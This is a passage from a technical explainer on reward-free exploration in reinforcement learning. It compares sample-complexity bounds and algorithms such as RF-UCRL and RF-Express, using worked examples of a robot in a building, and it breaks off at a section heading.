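# How much more exploration it takes to prepare an agent for every reward than for one

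## What does it mean to explore before the reward is known?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its environment moves to a new state, and a number called the reward measures how good that step was. The agent tries to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Ordinarily it sees the reward as it goes, so it can concentrate on the parts of the environment that yield the most reward and neglect the rest.

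In reward-free exploration, the agent first gathers experience without any reward. It is then given a reward and must work out near-optimal behaviour from the experience it already has. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its current form in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They were motivated by how engineers write reward functions in practice. Engineers run the learner, dislike its behaviour, change the reward and run it again. Each rerun repeats the exploration, although the environment has not changed. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of recommender systems, whose operators keep adjusting the balance between conflicting objectives, and robots that must navigate to many goals. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, add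 scientific experiments and personalised medicine, where it may be impossible to define the reward during data collection.

An agent that explores once for every possible reward doesn't have to explore again when the reward changes, but it presumably needs more exploration than an agent preparing for a single reward. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly how much more, and their answers vary greatly with the assumptions about the environment.

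### A robot in a building

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At step h the agent is in state s, picks an action a, earns a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state, action and step. After H steps the agent starts a new episode. The agent knows S, A and H in advance but not the transition probabilities. In a tabular MDP it also cannot infer anything about one state from its experience in another.

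A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state at every step. A policy's value is its average total reward per episode. The optimal policy has the highest value, and a policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of that.

Suppose a robot starts each three-step episode in the lobby of a building that also has an office and a storeroom. The reward is 1 for every step that the robot begins in the office and 0 for every other step. Two doors lead from the lobby to the office. The front door opens nine times in ten and the side door eight times in ten; when a door sticks, the robot stays in the lobby and may try again. A robot that always tries the front door, and stays in the office once inside, earns nothing at step 1, 0.9 on average at step 2 and 0.99 at step 3, for an optimal value of 1.89. Using the side door instead yields 0.8 + 0.96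 = 1.76, which is 0.13 less, so either door is acceptable if the allowed shortfall is ε = 0.2. Waiting a step before trying the front door yields only 0.9, which falls short by more than ε.

The robot does not know how often the doors stick, so it has to try them. Because an unlucky run of trials can always mislead it, no guarantee can be absolute. The achievable guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy the agent has learned after N episodes is within ε of optimal. Steier (2025) calls this the PAC promise (for "probably approximately correct") in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. The sample complexity is the number of episodes the agent needs before the promise holds.

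If the reward is now in the storeroom, a robot that has spent its episodes on the two office doors has good estimates for those doors but none for the storeroom door.

### Two phases and one guarantee

Jin and colleagues divide the problem into an exploration phase and a planning phase. During exploration, the agent runs K episodes. Before each episode it chooses a policy, which may depend on everything it saw in earlier episodes. It then acts for H steps and records the states and actions, but sees no reward. During planning, the agent receives a reward function r and must compute a policy for it from the record alone. Planning uses computation but no further episodes, so the sample complexity is K.

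To state the guarantee, write V*(r) for the best value attainable under reward r, π_r for the policy the agent computes when it receives r, and V(π_r; r) for the value of that policy under r. Then the requirement is

Pr [ V*(r) − V(π_r; r) ≤ ε for every reward function r ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee puts "for every" inside the probability statement, so with probability at least 1 − δ the agent gathers a record that works for all rewards at once. A weaker guarantee would put "for every" outside, so that each reward separately has a chance of at most δ of going wrong. If δ = 0.01 and there are ten thousand candidate rewards, the weaker guarantee allows every record to contain flaws that spoil a hundred of them, and someone who studied the record could pick one of those hundred every time. Under the stronger guarantee, there is at least a 99% chance that the record has no flaw that spoils any of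 the rewards.

Jin and colleagues prove the stronger statement. The rewards may be adversarial, unlimited in number and adaptive, meaning that whoever supplies them can first look at the data and at the policies computed for earlier rewards. An engineer who rewrites the reward after watching a policy misbehave is choosing it adaptively, so the weaker statement would not cover the case that motivated the problem. One record can serve all these rewards because the agent only has to learn the transition probabilities, which are the same for every reward.

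### Four tasks

Between one known reward and all possible rewards lie some intermediate cases, and theorists treat four tasks separately.

| Task | What the agent has while it explores | What it must handle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Single-reward learning | The reward, or sight of it in each episode | That reward |
| Multi-reward learning | All M rewards | Each of the M rewards |
| Reward-agnostic exploration | No rewards | Rewards from a finite list of M, fixed independently of the data |
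| Reward-free exploration | No rewards | Any reward at all |

In the building example, single-reward learning means the manager tells the robot at the start to reach the office. In multi-reward learning, the manager instead gives it a list of destinations, perhaps fifty. Chen and Zhang (2026) study this case in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* and let the agent use the list to guide its exploration, so it can skip a wing that matters to none of the fifty. In reward-agnostic exploration, the robot can't see the list while it explores. The manager still writes the list before the robot sets out, so he can't choose destinations to exploit gaps in the robot's record. In reward-free exploration there is no list, and the manager may read the record before choosing destinations.

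Definitions differ in what the agent is told about the reward. Ridel and Cohen let the reward-agnostic agent know the class from which the reward will come, though the length of their data collection depends only on the size of the class. Zhang and colleagues, who call the problem task-agnostic, reveal less than the others do. Even after exploration, their agent never receives the reward functions, only a sampled reward for each step in its record, so it has to estimate the rewards as well as the transitions. They prove that the exploration this requires keeps growing as tasks are added, so no finite record could be enough for an unlimited number of them. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent receives the complete reward function.

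When rewards are complete in this sense, each task in the table is at least as hard as the one above it. An agent that can prepare for any reward can prepare for a sealed list, and an agent that can prepare for a sealed list can handle an open one by ignoring the list until exploration ends. Single-reward learning is the special case of an open list with one entry.

The exploration ratio is the sample complexity of preparing for many rewards divided by that of learning for a single reward in the same class of environments. For an open list of M rewards, the ratio need not exceed M, since the agent can run a single-reward learner for each entry. It is actually far lower, growing roughly with the logarithm of M for both open and sealed lists. The ratio is finite even for reward-free exploration. Steier describes it as an extra factor of S upfront in the tabular case.

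### What the bounds claim

A minimax upper bound is a number of episodes within which some algorithm meets the guarantee in every MDP of a given size. A minimax lower bound is a number such that, for every algorithm, there is at least one MDP of that size in which the algorithm needs at least that many episodes. Most MDPs of that size may still be easy, since the lower bound only rules out an algorithm that is fast in all of them. When the two bounds match, they establish how many episodes are needed in the worst case.

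For single-reward learning, the upper and lower bounds match at SAH³/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms. The lower bound comes from Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, and their construction shows where each factor comes from. The agent begins in a waiting state and decides when to leave. It then walks down a branching tree of corridors to one of many end rooms and takes an action there. This leads to a good state or a bad one with equal probability, and late in the episode the good state starts to give a reward of 1 per step. The agent has to find the one combination of step, end room and action that makes the good state slightly more likely.

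There are on the order of HSA combinations of step, room and action, and each episode tests one of them. The good state is worth on the order of H in total, so to come within ε of the optimum, an agent has to detect a difference in probability of order ε/H. Telling a fair coin from one with a bias of ε/H takes about (H/ε)² tosses, so testing all the combinations takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. The rewards in this construction are the same whichever combination is special, so all the difficulty is in the transitions.

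*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves the matching upper bound using a modified version of an algorithm called MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation). MVP keeps a running estimate of the transition probabilities, adds a bonus to actions it has tried few times, and in each episode follows the policy that looks best with the bonuses included. Its regret, the total shortfall from the optimum over K episodes, is at most √(SAH³K) up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode is then at most √(SAH³/K), which drops to ε once K reaches SAH³/ε². A simulator that let the learner sample any state and action at will would not improve on this order, so the difficulty of reaching states is not the main reason the learner needs this many episodes.

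### Why published bounds seem to disagree

Jin and colleagues give the single-reward rate as SAH²/ε², not SAH³/ε². *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) has a leading term of SA/ε², with no power of H. These differences come from the papers' conventions, not from errors.

Papers differ on whether the transition probabilities may change with the step. If they may, what the robot learns about a door at step 5 is no help at step 15, and it has H sets of probabilities to learn instead of one. In the construction with the tree of corridors, fixed transitions make the special action work at every step, so the agent no longer has to search for the right moment. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues confirm that the lower bound then falls to SAH²/ε². Some papers define an MDP with step-dependent transitions but compare their results with a lower bound proved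 for fixed ones, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Ridel and Cohen avoid much of this confusion by listing the step-dependent lower bounds in a separate column of their comparison of results.

Papers also differ in how they scale rewards. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, an episode's total can reach H, and ε is measured on that scale. Zhang, Du and Ji instead cap the total at 1, so ε is a fraction of the largest possible total. Replacing ε with εH converts a bound from the first scale to the second, which divides a bound proportional to 1/ε² by H². This is why the H⁵ in a reward-free bound from Jin and colleagues becomes H³ in the later paper. The conversion is exact only when no step's reward can exceed 1/H. Capping only the total also allows the whole reward to arrive in one step, as in Go, where only the result counts, and algorithms for that case are harder to analyse.

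O marks an upper bound, Ω a lower bound and Θ matching upper and lower bounds, all without constant factors. A tilde over the letter means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors, but authors choose which ones. Zhang, Du and Ji omit logarithms of S, A, H and 1/ε and keep log(1/δ). Some authors also count individual steps instead of episodes, which adds a factor of H.

From here on, unless a result depends on another choice, transition probabilities may change from step to step, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and exploration is measured in episodes.

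### The cost of one reward in a larger building

To put numbers on the formulas, take a building with S = 1,000 locations, A = 10 actions in each and H = 20 steps per episode, and set ε = 0.2. The most an episode can pay is 20, so the robot may fall short of the optimum by one per cent of that maximum. The leading term of the single-reward cost is

SAH³/ε² = 1,000 × 10 × 8,000 / 0.04 = 2 × 10⁹ episodes,

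or 4 × 10¹⁰ individual steps.

The figure of two billion episodes leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it is not a forecast. The theorem of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues includes a constant of 1/3456 and a factor of log(1/δ), which at δ = 1/16 put the proven lower bound near 1.6 million episodes. The upper bound is much higher. The regret bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for MVP contains log(SAHK/δ) raised to the fifth power. At this size that factor is above 60 million, so the theorem guarantees success only after more than 10¹⁷ episodes, even before its unspecified constant is included. Both bounds also refer to the hardest environment of this size. A real building is unlikely to have just one useful action that is available only at a particular minute of the day, and Zhang and colleagues note that algorithms often do far better in practice than their worst-case guarantees.

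The leading term can also mislead in the other direction. Before the result for MVP, bounds with the right leading term also had a burn-in term, which grows more slowly as ε shrinks but is larger until ε is small. For UCBVI, an algorithm from 2017, the burn-in term is S²AH³/ε. In the thousand-location building, that is 4 × 10¹¹ episodes, two hundred times the leading term, and it remains larger until ε falls below 0.001. The MVP bound has no burn-in term, so it matches the lower bound's scaling at ε = 0.2 as well as in the limit of small ε.

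The formula is most useful for showing how the required exploration scales. Halving ε quadruples it, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by eight. In the worst case, preparing for every reward multiplies it by another factor of S, from 2 × 10⁹ to 2 × 10¹².

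## How can an agent collect data that will serve any reward?

An agent that knows its reward can use it to decide where to go next. Otherwise it needs another rule, and the simplest would be to try every action in every state equally often. Steier explains that neglecting a state is dangerous because someone can later put the whole reward there. But an agent that learns by running episodes has to reach a state before it can sample it, and chance may keep it out of some states whatever it does.

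### Why equal coverage is wasteful

Suppose the thousand-location building has a vault that the robot can enter at most once in ten million episodes. The robot would need about a billion episodes to enter it a hundred times. Even if the vault gave the maximum reward for all 20 steps, the best policy would collect an average of only 20 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.000002 per episode there, so the robot can ignore the vault if the allowed shortfall is 0.2.

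R-max is an algorithm from 2002, and Jin and colleagues analysed a version of it that works without rewards. The agent treats a state as known once it has tried each action there m times. In each episode it plans as if every unknown state gave a reward of 1 and every known state gave 0, which sends it towards unknown states. The quota m is the same for the lobby as for a state that the robot can reach only once in a thousand episodes. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, m has to be about SH⁸/ε², and the agent has to continue until its chance of meeting an unknown state falls to about ε/H³. With up to SA pairs of states and actions to try m times each, the total is S²AH¹¹/ε³ episodes. The bound also grows in proportion to 1/δ, whereas the bounds for better algorithms grow only with log(1/δ).

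Their own algorithm instead requires data from each state in proportion to how reachable it is. They call a state significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with at least a threshold probability θ. They set θ = ε/(2SH²), which is one in four million for the building at ε = 0.2.

The threshold has to be this low because small errors add up across states and steps. At each step there may be up to S insignificant states, and the agent enters each with probability below θ. Once there, its forecast of the remaining reward can be wrong by at most H. The insignificant states therefore add at most SθH to the error at one step and SθH² over an episode, which equals ε/2. This bound holds for every policy and every reward, so the agent doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities in these states at all.

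### Learning to reach each significant state

To learn how to reach a state s at step h, the agent defines its own reward, which is 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. A policy's value under this reward is its probability of being in s at that step, so any single-reward learner can find a policy that gets there about as often as possible. The agent can compute this reward from the states it sees, without any information about the real reward.

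Jin and colleagues run a separate learner for each combination of state and step, or 20,000 learners for the building. Each learner runs for N₀ episodes, and the agent keeps every policy the learners tried. The agent doesn't know in advance which states are significant, so it also runs learners for insignificant states, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The choice of learner matters. Jin and colleagues use EULER, which Zanette and Brunskill published in 2019, because its error shrinks when the best attainable value is small. Let λ be the highest probability with which any policy reaches s at step h. After N₀ episodes, the average policy that EULER has tried falls short of λ by at most

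√(SAHλ/N₀) + S²AH⁴/N₀,

up to constants and logarithms. The agent only needs this shortfall to be below λ/2, so that its policies reach s at least half as often as the best policy does. The second term is the more demanding one, and it requires N₀ to be about S²AH⁴/λ. If the first term did not contain λ, the number of episodes would have to grow as 1/λ², and states that are barely significant would become far more expensive.

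A policy that is good at reaching the storeroom gives no guidance on what to do there. The agent therefore changes each policy only at its target state and step, where the policy now picks an action uniformly at random. The agent then pools the policies from all the learners. For each of N further episodes, it draws a policy from the pool at random, follows it and records what happens.

These steps determine how well the data cover the environment. Write μ_h(s, a) for the probability that an episode drawn this way visits state s and takes action a at step h. Jin and colleagues prove that, for every policy π, every action a and every significant state s at step h,

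P_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a) ≤ 2SAH,

where P_h^π(s, a) is the probability that π does the same. The factor 2 arises because the learned policies reach the state at least half as often as the best one. The random choice of action gives the factor A, and the factor SH is there because only one policy in SH comes from the learner for that state and step.

In the building, 2SAH is 400,000. If some policy can bring the robot to the storeroom door at step 5 in half of all episodes, the pooled policies bring it there and make it try any particular action in at least one episode in 800,000. This guaranteed share is very small, but it shrinks only in proportion to how often the best policy for reaching the door can get there at that step.

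Learning the pool takes about S⁴AH⁷/ε episodes in total, since each of the SH learners needs about S²AH⁴/θ episodes at the threshold θ. This total is the burn-in term of the algorithm's bound. It grows only as 1/ε because the learners are used just to find routes, which the agent can do without estimating the transition probabilities precisely.

### From the record to a plan

When exploration ends, the agent estimates each transition probability by counting. If it tried the storeroom door 200 times at step 5 and got through 150 times, its estimate is 0.75. These estimates form a model of the environment in which the agent can compute the value of any policy under any reward.

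Jin and colleagues show that these computed values are accurate even though some of the estimated probabilities may be badly wrong. For significant states, they first bound the error in the agent's forecast of the reward still to come. On the collected data, the average squared error is at most about H²S/N, whatever the reward. Another policy may visit the same states and actions up to 2SAH times as often as the data do, which multiplies the average squared error by at most that factor. Taking the square root and adding up H steps gives

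H · √(2SAH · H²S/N), which is about √(S²AH⁵/N).

This falls to ε once N reaches S²AH⁵/ε². One factor of S comes from the coverage ratio, and the other comes from requiring the forecasts to be accurate for all possible future values at once. No algorithm can avoid the combined S².

Accurate values are enough for planning. The robot's two routes to the office have true values of 1.89 through the front door and 1.76 through the side door. If the robot computes 1.80 for the front door and 1.85 for the side door, both within 0.1 of the truth, it picks the side door and loses only 0.13. With errors of at most 0.1, it can never lose more than 0.2, because the better route's value can be at most 0.1 too low and the worse route's at most 0.1 too high.

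If the computed value of every policy is within ε of its true value, the policy with the highest computed value is within 2ε of the true optimum. Jin and colleagues allow another ε for a planner that finds only a near-optimal policy in the model, so their guarantee is 3ε. To bring the total error down to ε, the agent can use ε/3 in place of ε, which changes the bound only by a constant factor.

Because the computed values are accurate for all policies and rewards at once, the guarantee also covers rewards chosen after looking at the collected data. The agent can plan by value iteration, which works backwards from the last step, or by natural policy gradient, which improves a policy gradually.

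### Going where the estimates are worst

An agent that runs 20,000 separate learners makes little use of what it has already learned. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more direct method, RF-UCRL. The agent needs accurate value estimates for all policies and rewards, so it keeps an upper bound on their error and goes wherever the bound is largest.

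The error has two sources. After the robot tries a door, it may be wrong about where the door leads, and it may be wrong about what it can earn afterwards. RF-UCRL adds the two, starting from the end of the episode and working backwards:

E_h(s, a) = (H − h) · √(2β/n) + Σ p̂_h(s′ | s, a) · max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b).

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s at step h, and p̂ is its current estimate of the transition probabilities. The sum runs over possible next states s′, and b is the agent's next action. The quantity β sets the width of the confidence interval and grows roughly in proportion to S. The algorithm caps E_h at H − h because no error can exceed the reward still available, and it sets E_h to this maximum for actions the agent hasn't tried.

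The formula doesn't depend on the reward because it uses H − h, the most the agent can earn after step h under any reward. It doesn't depend on a particular policy either, because it always uses the next action with the largest error.

At each step of every episode, the agent takes the action with the largest E. It stops when the bound at the starting state is at most ε/2. Its estimate of every policy's value is then accurate to within ε/2, so it can find a policy within ε of optimal for any reward. The method doesn't need a separate threshold for significant states, because the formula weights the error in each later state by the estimated probability of reaching it. The vault therefore barely affects the bound in the lobby.

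In each of the T episodes before the agent stops, the bound at the start is above ε/2, so the total over all of them is at least of order Tε. But each visit shrinks a bonus, and Kaufmann and colleagues show that the total can't exceed about H²√(SAβT). Together, these limits mean that the number of episodes T is at most of order SAH⁴β/ε², which is S²AH⁴/ε² when β is of order S.

This saves a factor of H in the leading term and removes the burn-in term S⁴AH⁷/ε, which matters more unless ε is tiny. It also improves the dependence on δ. When near certainty is required, so that log(1/δ) is larger than S, the bound grows as (SAH⁴/ε²) log(1/δ). The corresponding term in Jin and colleagues' bound contains S⁴ and the cube of the logarithm.

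Fiechter had proposed nearly the same algorithm in 1994 for learning under one reward, before anyone posed the problem of exploring for every reward. Kaufmann and colleagues believe his confidence intervals were too narrow to support his guarantee, and they replaced his analysis with a sharper one.

They also tested RF-UCRL in an artificial corridor of 31 states, where the agent starts in the middle and each move has a one-in-ten chance of going the wrong way. With 20 steps per episode, an agent that moved at random never reached the ends. RF-UCRL explored the whole corridor, and its value estimates were almost as good as those of an agent that could sample any state at will. A related algorithm that was given the reward, which lay at the right-hand end, concentrated on that half and needed far fewer episodes to meet its guarantee. The comparison left out Jin and colleagues' algorithm because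 its theorem doesn't specify the constants in N₀ and N, so the number of episodes it needed was unknown.

### A bonus that shrinks faster

RF-UCRL's formula allows for the worst case at every step of an episode, where the agent's future reward depends as heavily as possible on what happens next. This is too pessimistic, because the worst case can't occur at every step. If the robot's whole reward depends on whether the front door opens at step 1, little uncertainty about the reward remains after that step.

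At each step, the reward the agent can expect from the rest of the episode varies with the state it enters next. If state and action determine each step's reward, the variances at the separate steps add up to the variance of the episode's total reward. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². The variance at any single step can also be of order H², so bounding each step separately would give a looser bound of order H³ for the episode.

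Single-reward learners already used this fact to save a factor of H. For reward-free exploration there is an obstacle, because the agent can't compute the variance of a reward it has not seen. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, found a way round it with an algorithm called RF-Express. Leaving out the constants and the averaging over states, the error in a policy's value is a sum over steps of √(Var_h/n_h), where Var_h is the variance at step h and n_h the number of visits. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits the sum into two parts:

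Σ √(Var_h/n_h) ≤ √(Σ Var_h) · √(Σ 1/n_h) ≤ H · √(Σ 1/n_h).

The part with the variances is at most H for every reward, so the agent doesn't need to know it. The rest depends only on the visit counts, and the agent can reduce it during exploration.

RF-Express therefore uses an exploration bonus proportional to 1/n, where most earlier algorithms used 1/√n. After 100 visits to a door, the usual bonus has fallen to a tenth of its value after the first visit and the RF-Express bonus to a hundredth, so the agent moves on to less familiar doors sooner. The bonus can shrink this fast because it tracks the squared error, and the error of an average over n samples shrinks as 1/√n. The algorithm takes a square root at the end, when it converts the sum of bonuses into a bound on the error at the starting state. It stops when that bound is at most ε/2.

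The agent now needs S²AH³/ε² episodes, which is H times fewer than with RF-UCRL, or 20 times fewer in the building. The theorem's constant is still large, at more than two million before logarithmic factors, so the result shows how exploration scales but is little use for predicting how long a given robot would take.

### When transitions do not depend on the step

Zhang, Du and Ji removed a further factor of H from the bound for environments where an action has the same effect at every step. With the total reward of an episode capped at 1, their bound of S²A/ε² depends on H only logarithmically.

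Their algorithm sorts pairs of states and actions by how reachable they are. It runs in about log₂(2H/ε) stages, and the quota of visits halves from one stage to the next. Within a stage, the agent receives an artificial reward of 1 for visiting any pair still below the quota, and no reward for visiting a pair that has reached it. At the end of stage i, no policy can visit the remaining pairs more than H/2^i times per episode on average. If one could, the learner would have found it and collected more visits than the quotas allow. Pairs that are hard to visit thus end up with small quotas, and a single learner handles a whole group of them.

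But average visits can be misleading when episodes are long. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and at each step the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a trap it can't leave until the episode ends. The agent falls in about once in a thousand episodes, but then stays for 500 steps on average. The trap therefore gets an average of half a visit per episode, which makes it look important, although 999 episodes in 1,000 contain no visit at all. An algorithm that required data in proportion to expected visits would need many more episodes when the horizon is long. Ignoring the trap lowers the expected total reward by only about 0.001, because the total reward is at most 1.

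Zhang, Du and Ji therefore count only a limited number of visits to each group per episode. They need the same limit during planning, but tracking every visit count would make the set of states exponentially larger. Instead, they approximate the limit in a way that an ordinary planner can handle, by adding a final state to the model that gives no reward. If the limit for a group is Z visits, each visit to the group sends the agent to this final state with probability 1/Z.

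With rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound becomes S²AH²/ε², which matches the lower bound that Jin and colleagues proved for fixed transitions.

### One run with a changing reward

All these algorithms collect data with many policies. An alternative is to find a single policy that covers everything well. Hazan and colleagues had tried this earlier, in 2018, by maximising entropy, which means spreading the agent's visits over the states as evenly as possible. Jin and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing good coverage this way requires solving the maximisation to an accuracy of about 1/S. The known algorithm can do so with an amount of data that grows as S² divided by the cube of that accuracy, which gives S⁵. Ridel and Cohen cite S⁵ as what the method requires, but Jin and colleagues showed only that it is sufficient and left open whether a sharper analysis would lower it.

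Ridel and Cohen's starting point is a different objective. The occupancy μ_h(s, a) of a policy is the probability that it visits state s and takes action a at step h. They consider the policy that minimises

−Σ log μ_h(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps. Optimisation theorists call this a log barrier because it rises without limit as any occupancy approaches zero. Doubling a rare occupancy improves the sum as much as doubling a common one, so it pays to look after the corners.

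The best policy for this objective, with occupancies μ*, has a remarkable property. Suppose one shifts a small part of the episodes from it to some other policy π. The rate at which Σ log μ changes is

Σ μ_h^π(s, a)/μ*_h(s, a) − SAH.

At the optimum no such shift can help, so this is at most zero, and the ratios for all states, actions and steps add up to at most SAH. Jin and colleagues' guarantee allows each ratio separately to be as large as 2SAH. (The calculation assumes that every pair is reachable; the algorithm handles the others separately.)

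The agent can't solve this problem directly because it doesn't know the transition probabilities. In 2024 Li, Yan and colleagues approached a similar objective in a series of small improvements, with a fresh run of a learning algorithm for each one. Ridel and Cohen use one continuous run. In each episode the agent receives an artificial reward of

1/(c + N_h(s, a)),

where N_h(s, a) is the number of times it has already taken action a in state s at step h, and c is a constant. The reward for a familiar action declines and the agent turns elsewhere. This imitates the log barrier, because the slope of log μ is 1/μ and the number of visits grows in proportion to the average occupancy.

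Since the reward changes after every episode, an ordinary single-reward learner is not enough. Ridel and Cohen adapt an online algorithm by Rosenberg and Mansour, which does nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight even when an adversary chooses the rewards. To show that this produces good coverage, the proof compares the agent's total reward with that of any fixed policy. The agent's total is small because repeated visits to the same action yield rewards of roughly 1/c, 1/(c + 1), 1/(c + 2) and so on, and their sum grows only logarithmically. Over all actions, states and steps, the agent collects at most about SAH times a logarithm. The online guarantee means that no fixed policy would have collected much more.

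But a policy that often visited places the agent had rarely visited would have collected a lot of reward, because the rewards there stayed high. Its total reward would have been at least about the sum of the ratios of its occupancies to the agent's average occupancies, so that sum must also be at most about SAH, up to logarithms. The average of all the policies in the run therefore covers the environment almost as well as the ideal policy, although the agent never solved the original problem.

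The constant c, about 4SH² times a logarithm, keeps the artificial rewards small enough for the online algorithm. In the building it is above 1.6 million, so the first few visits hardly change the reward. The constant also accounts for places that are hard to reach. Pairs that the exploration policy visits with probability below about ε/(SAH²) fall outside the coverage guarantee, but Ridel and Cohen show that no policy visits them often enough to affect its value by more than about ε.

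This run takes S²AH⁴/ε episodes, which is S²H³ times fewer than Jin and colleagues' search for routes. In the building, that is eight billion times fewer. The run needs fewer episodes because it reuses data. Every route to the storeroom starts in the lobby, and 20,000 separate learners would each have to find out how the lobby doors behave. In a single run, the robot learns this once and can use it for every later destination.

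Afterwards the agent follows its exploration policy for S²AH³/ε² more episodes and estimates the transition probabilities. When it then plans, it subtracts a penalty from the value of actions it has rarely tried, so that a few lucky observations don't lead it to choose a bad policy.

### How the bounds have come down

The table lists the upper bounds for reward-free exploration as of October 2026, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is the sum of the leading and burn-in terms for the building at ε = 0.2.

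| Algorithm | Year | Transitions | Leading term | Burn-in term | Episodes in the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 2020 | May change with the step | S²AH⁵/ε² | S⁴AH⁷/ε | 6 × 10²² |
| RF-UCRL, Kaufmann and colleagues | 2020 | May change with the step | S²AH⁴/ε² | None | 4 × 10¹³ |
| RF-Express, Ménard and colleagues | 2020 | May change with the step | S²AH³/ε² | None | 2 × 10¹² |
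| Zhang, Du and Ji | 2020 | Fixed | S²AH²/ε² | None | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Ridel and Cohen | 2026 | May change with the step | S²AH³/ε² | S²AH⁴/ε | 1 × 10¹³ |

Almost all of the first figure comes from the burn-in term. The leading term of Jin and colleagues' bound is only 8 × 10¹⁴, and it doesn't exceed the burn-in term until ε falls below 1/(S²H²), which is 2.5 billionths in the building. At ε = 0.2, their bound is only about four times lower than the R-max bound, ignoring the R-max bound's dependence on δ. RF-UCRL's bound for the building is more than a billion times lower than theirs, although its leading term is only 20 times lower.

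Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that their algorithm does not improve on RF-Express for reward-free exploration. Its burn-in term dominates until ε is below 1/H, which is 0.05 here, and its benefit lies in the reward-agnostic case. Ménard and colleagues could compare RF-Express's bound only with a lower bound for fixed transitions, which was smaller by a factor of H, and they suspected that the lower bound was too weak. Ridel and Cohen closed this gap by proving that when transitions may change with the step, every algorithm needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes in the worst case, so only constants and logarithmic factors can still be improved. Chen and Zhang still listed this as the best reward-free rate in September 2026.

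## Why does preparing for every reward cost a factor of the number of states?

In a tabular MDP, the best algorithms need on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to learn one reward and S²AH³/ε² to prepare for every reward, so the exploration ratio is S. Jin and colleagues attribute the extra factor to the need for good coverage.

The factor comes from how many numbers the agent has to estimate. To prepare for one reward, it needs one average for each state, action and step, which makes SAH = 200,000 averages in the thousand-location building. To prepare for every reward, it needs the probability of each possible next state for each state, action and step, which makes S²AH = 200 million probabilities. This count doesn't prove that the agent needs S times as much exploration, though, because rough estimates of most of the probabilities might be enough.

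### One average or a whole distribution

Suppose the robot starts in a lobby with two lifts, and each lift takes it to one of four floors at random. It earns that floor's reward, which is between 0 and 1, and the episode ends. Its only decision is which lift to take.

If the robot knows that floors 1 and 3 each carry a reward of 1 and the others nothing, it can count how often each lift goes to either of them. After n trips in one lift, the fraction it measures is typically off by about 0.4/√n, or 0.04 after 100 trips, however many floors there are.

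If the agent doesn't know the reward, it has to keep a separate count for each floor. Here is what it might have recorded after 100 trips in each lift.

| | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Floor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lift, true probability | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Left lift, recorded share | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Right lift, true probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right lift, recorded share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

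If the reward is on floors 1 and 3, the left lift's value is 0.51 according to the record, and its true value is 0.50. If the reward is on floors 1 and 2, the recorded value is 0.53, but the true value is 0.46. The robot then chooses the left lift over the right one, which is worth 0.50, and loses 0.04. Each floor's figure is off by at most 0.04, but floors 1 and 2 are exactly the ones overstated in the record, so their errors add up to 0.07. The guarantee has to hold for every reward, including this one.

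With more floors there are more errors to add up. If a lift goes to S floors with equal probability, the recorded share of each floor is typically off by about 0.8/√(Sn). About half of the shares are too high, and together they overstate the truth by roughly

(S/2) · 0.8/√(Sn) = 0.4 · √(S/n).

With 1,000 floors and 10,000 trips, the error is therefore about 0.13 for the worst reward and 0.004 for a reward fixed in advance. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of trips, so reducing 0.13 to 0.004 takes 1,000 times as many trips. In general, with S floors, the robot has to use each lift S times as often to be ready for every reward.

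The total overstatement is called the total variation distance between the recorded and the true distribution. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that it also limits errors in longer episodes. For any policy and any reward, a mistaken distribution at one step increases the error in the policy's value by at most this distance times the reward still available. That is why the quantity β in RF-UCRL grows with S.

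The same factor appears if one counts rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 on each floor picks out a set of floors, and there are 2^S such sets. For one set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error above t after n trips to 2e^(−2nt²). All the sets are safe with probability 1 − δ if each fails with probability at most δ/2^S, and this holds once

n ≥ [(S + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2t²).

For a single set, the S + 1 becomes 1. With 1,000 floors, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 35,000 trips for all the sets and 265 for one. Being ready for every reward thus takes as many trips as being ready for one reward with a failure probability 2^1000 (about 10³⁰¹) times smaller. Allowing rewards between 0 and 1 doesn't increase the number of trips, because the worst case is always a reward that takes only the values 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues make a similar count for their upper bound.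 They cover all possible future values with a fine grid, and the logarithm of the number of grid points grows in proportion to S.

### Why one reward escapes the factor

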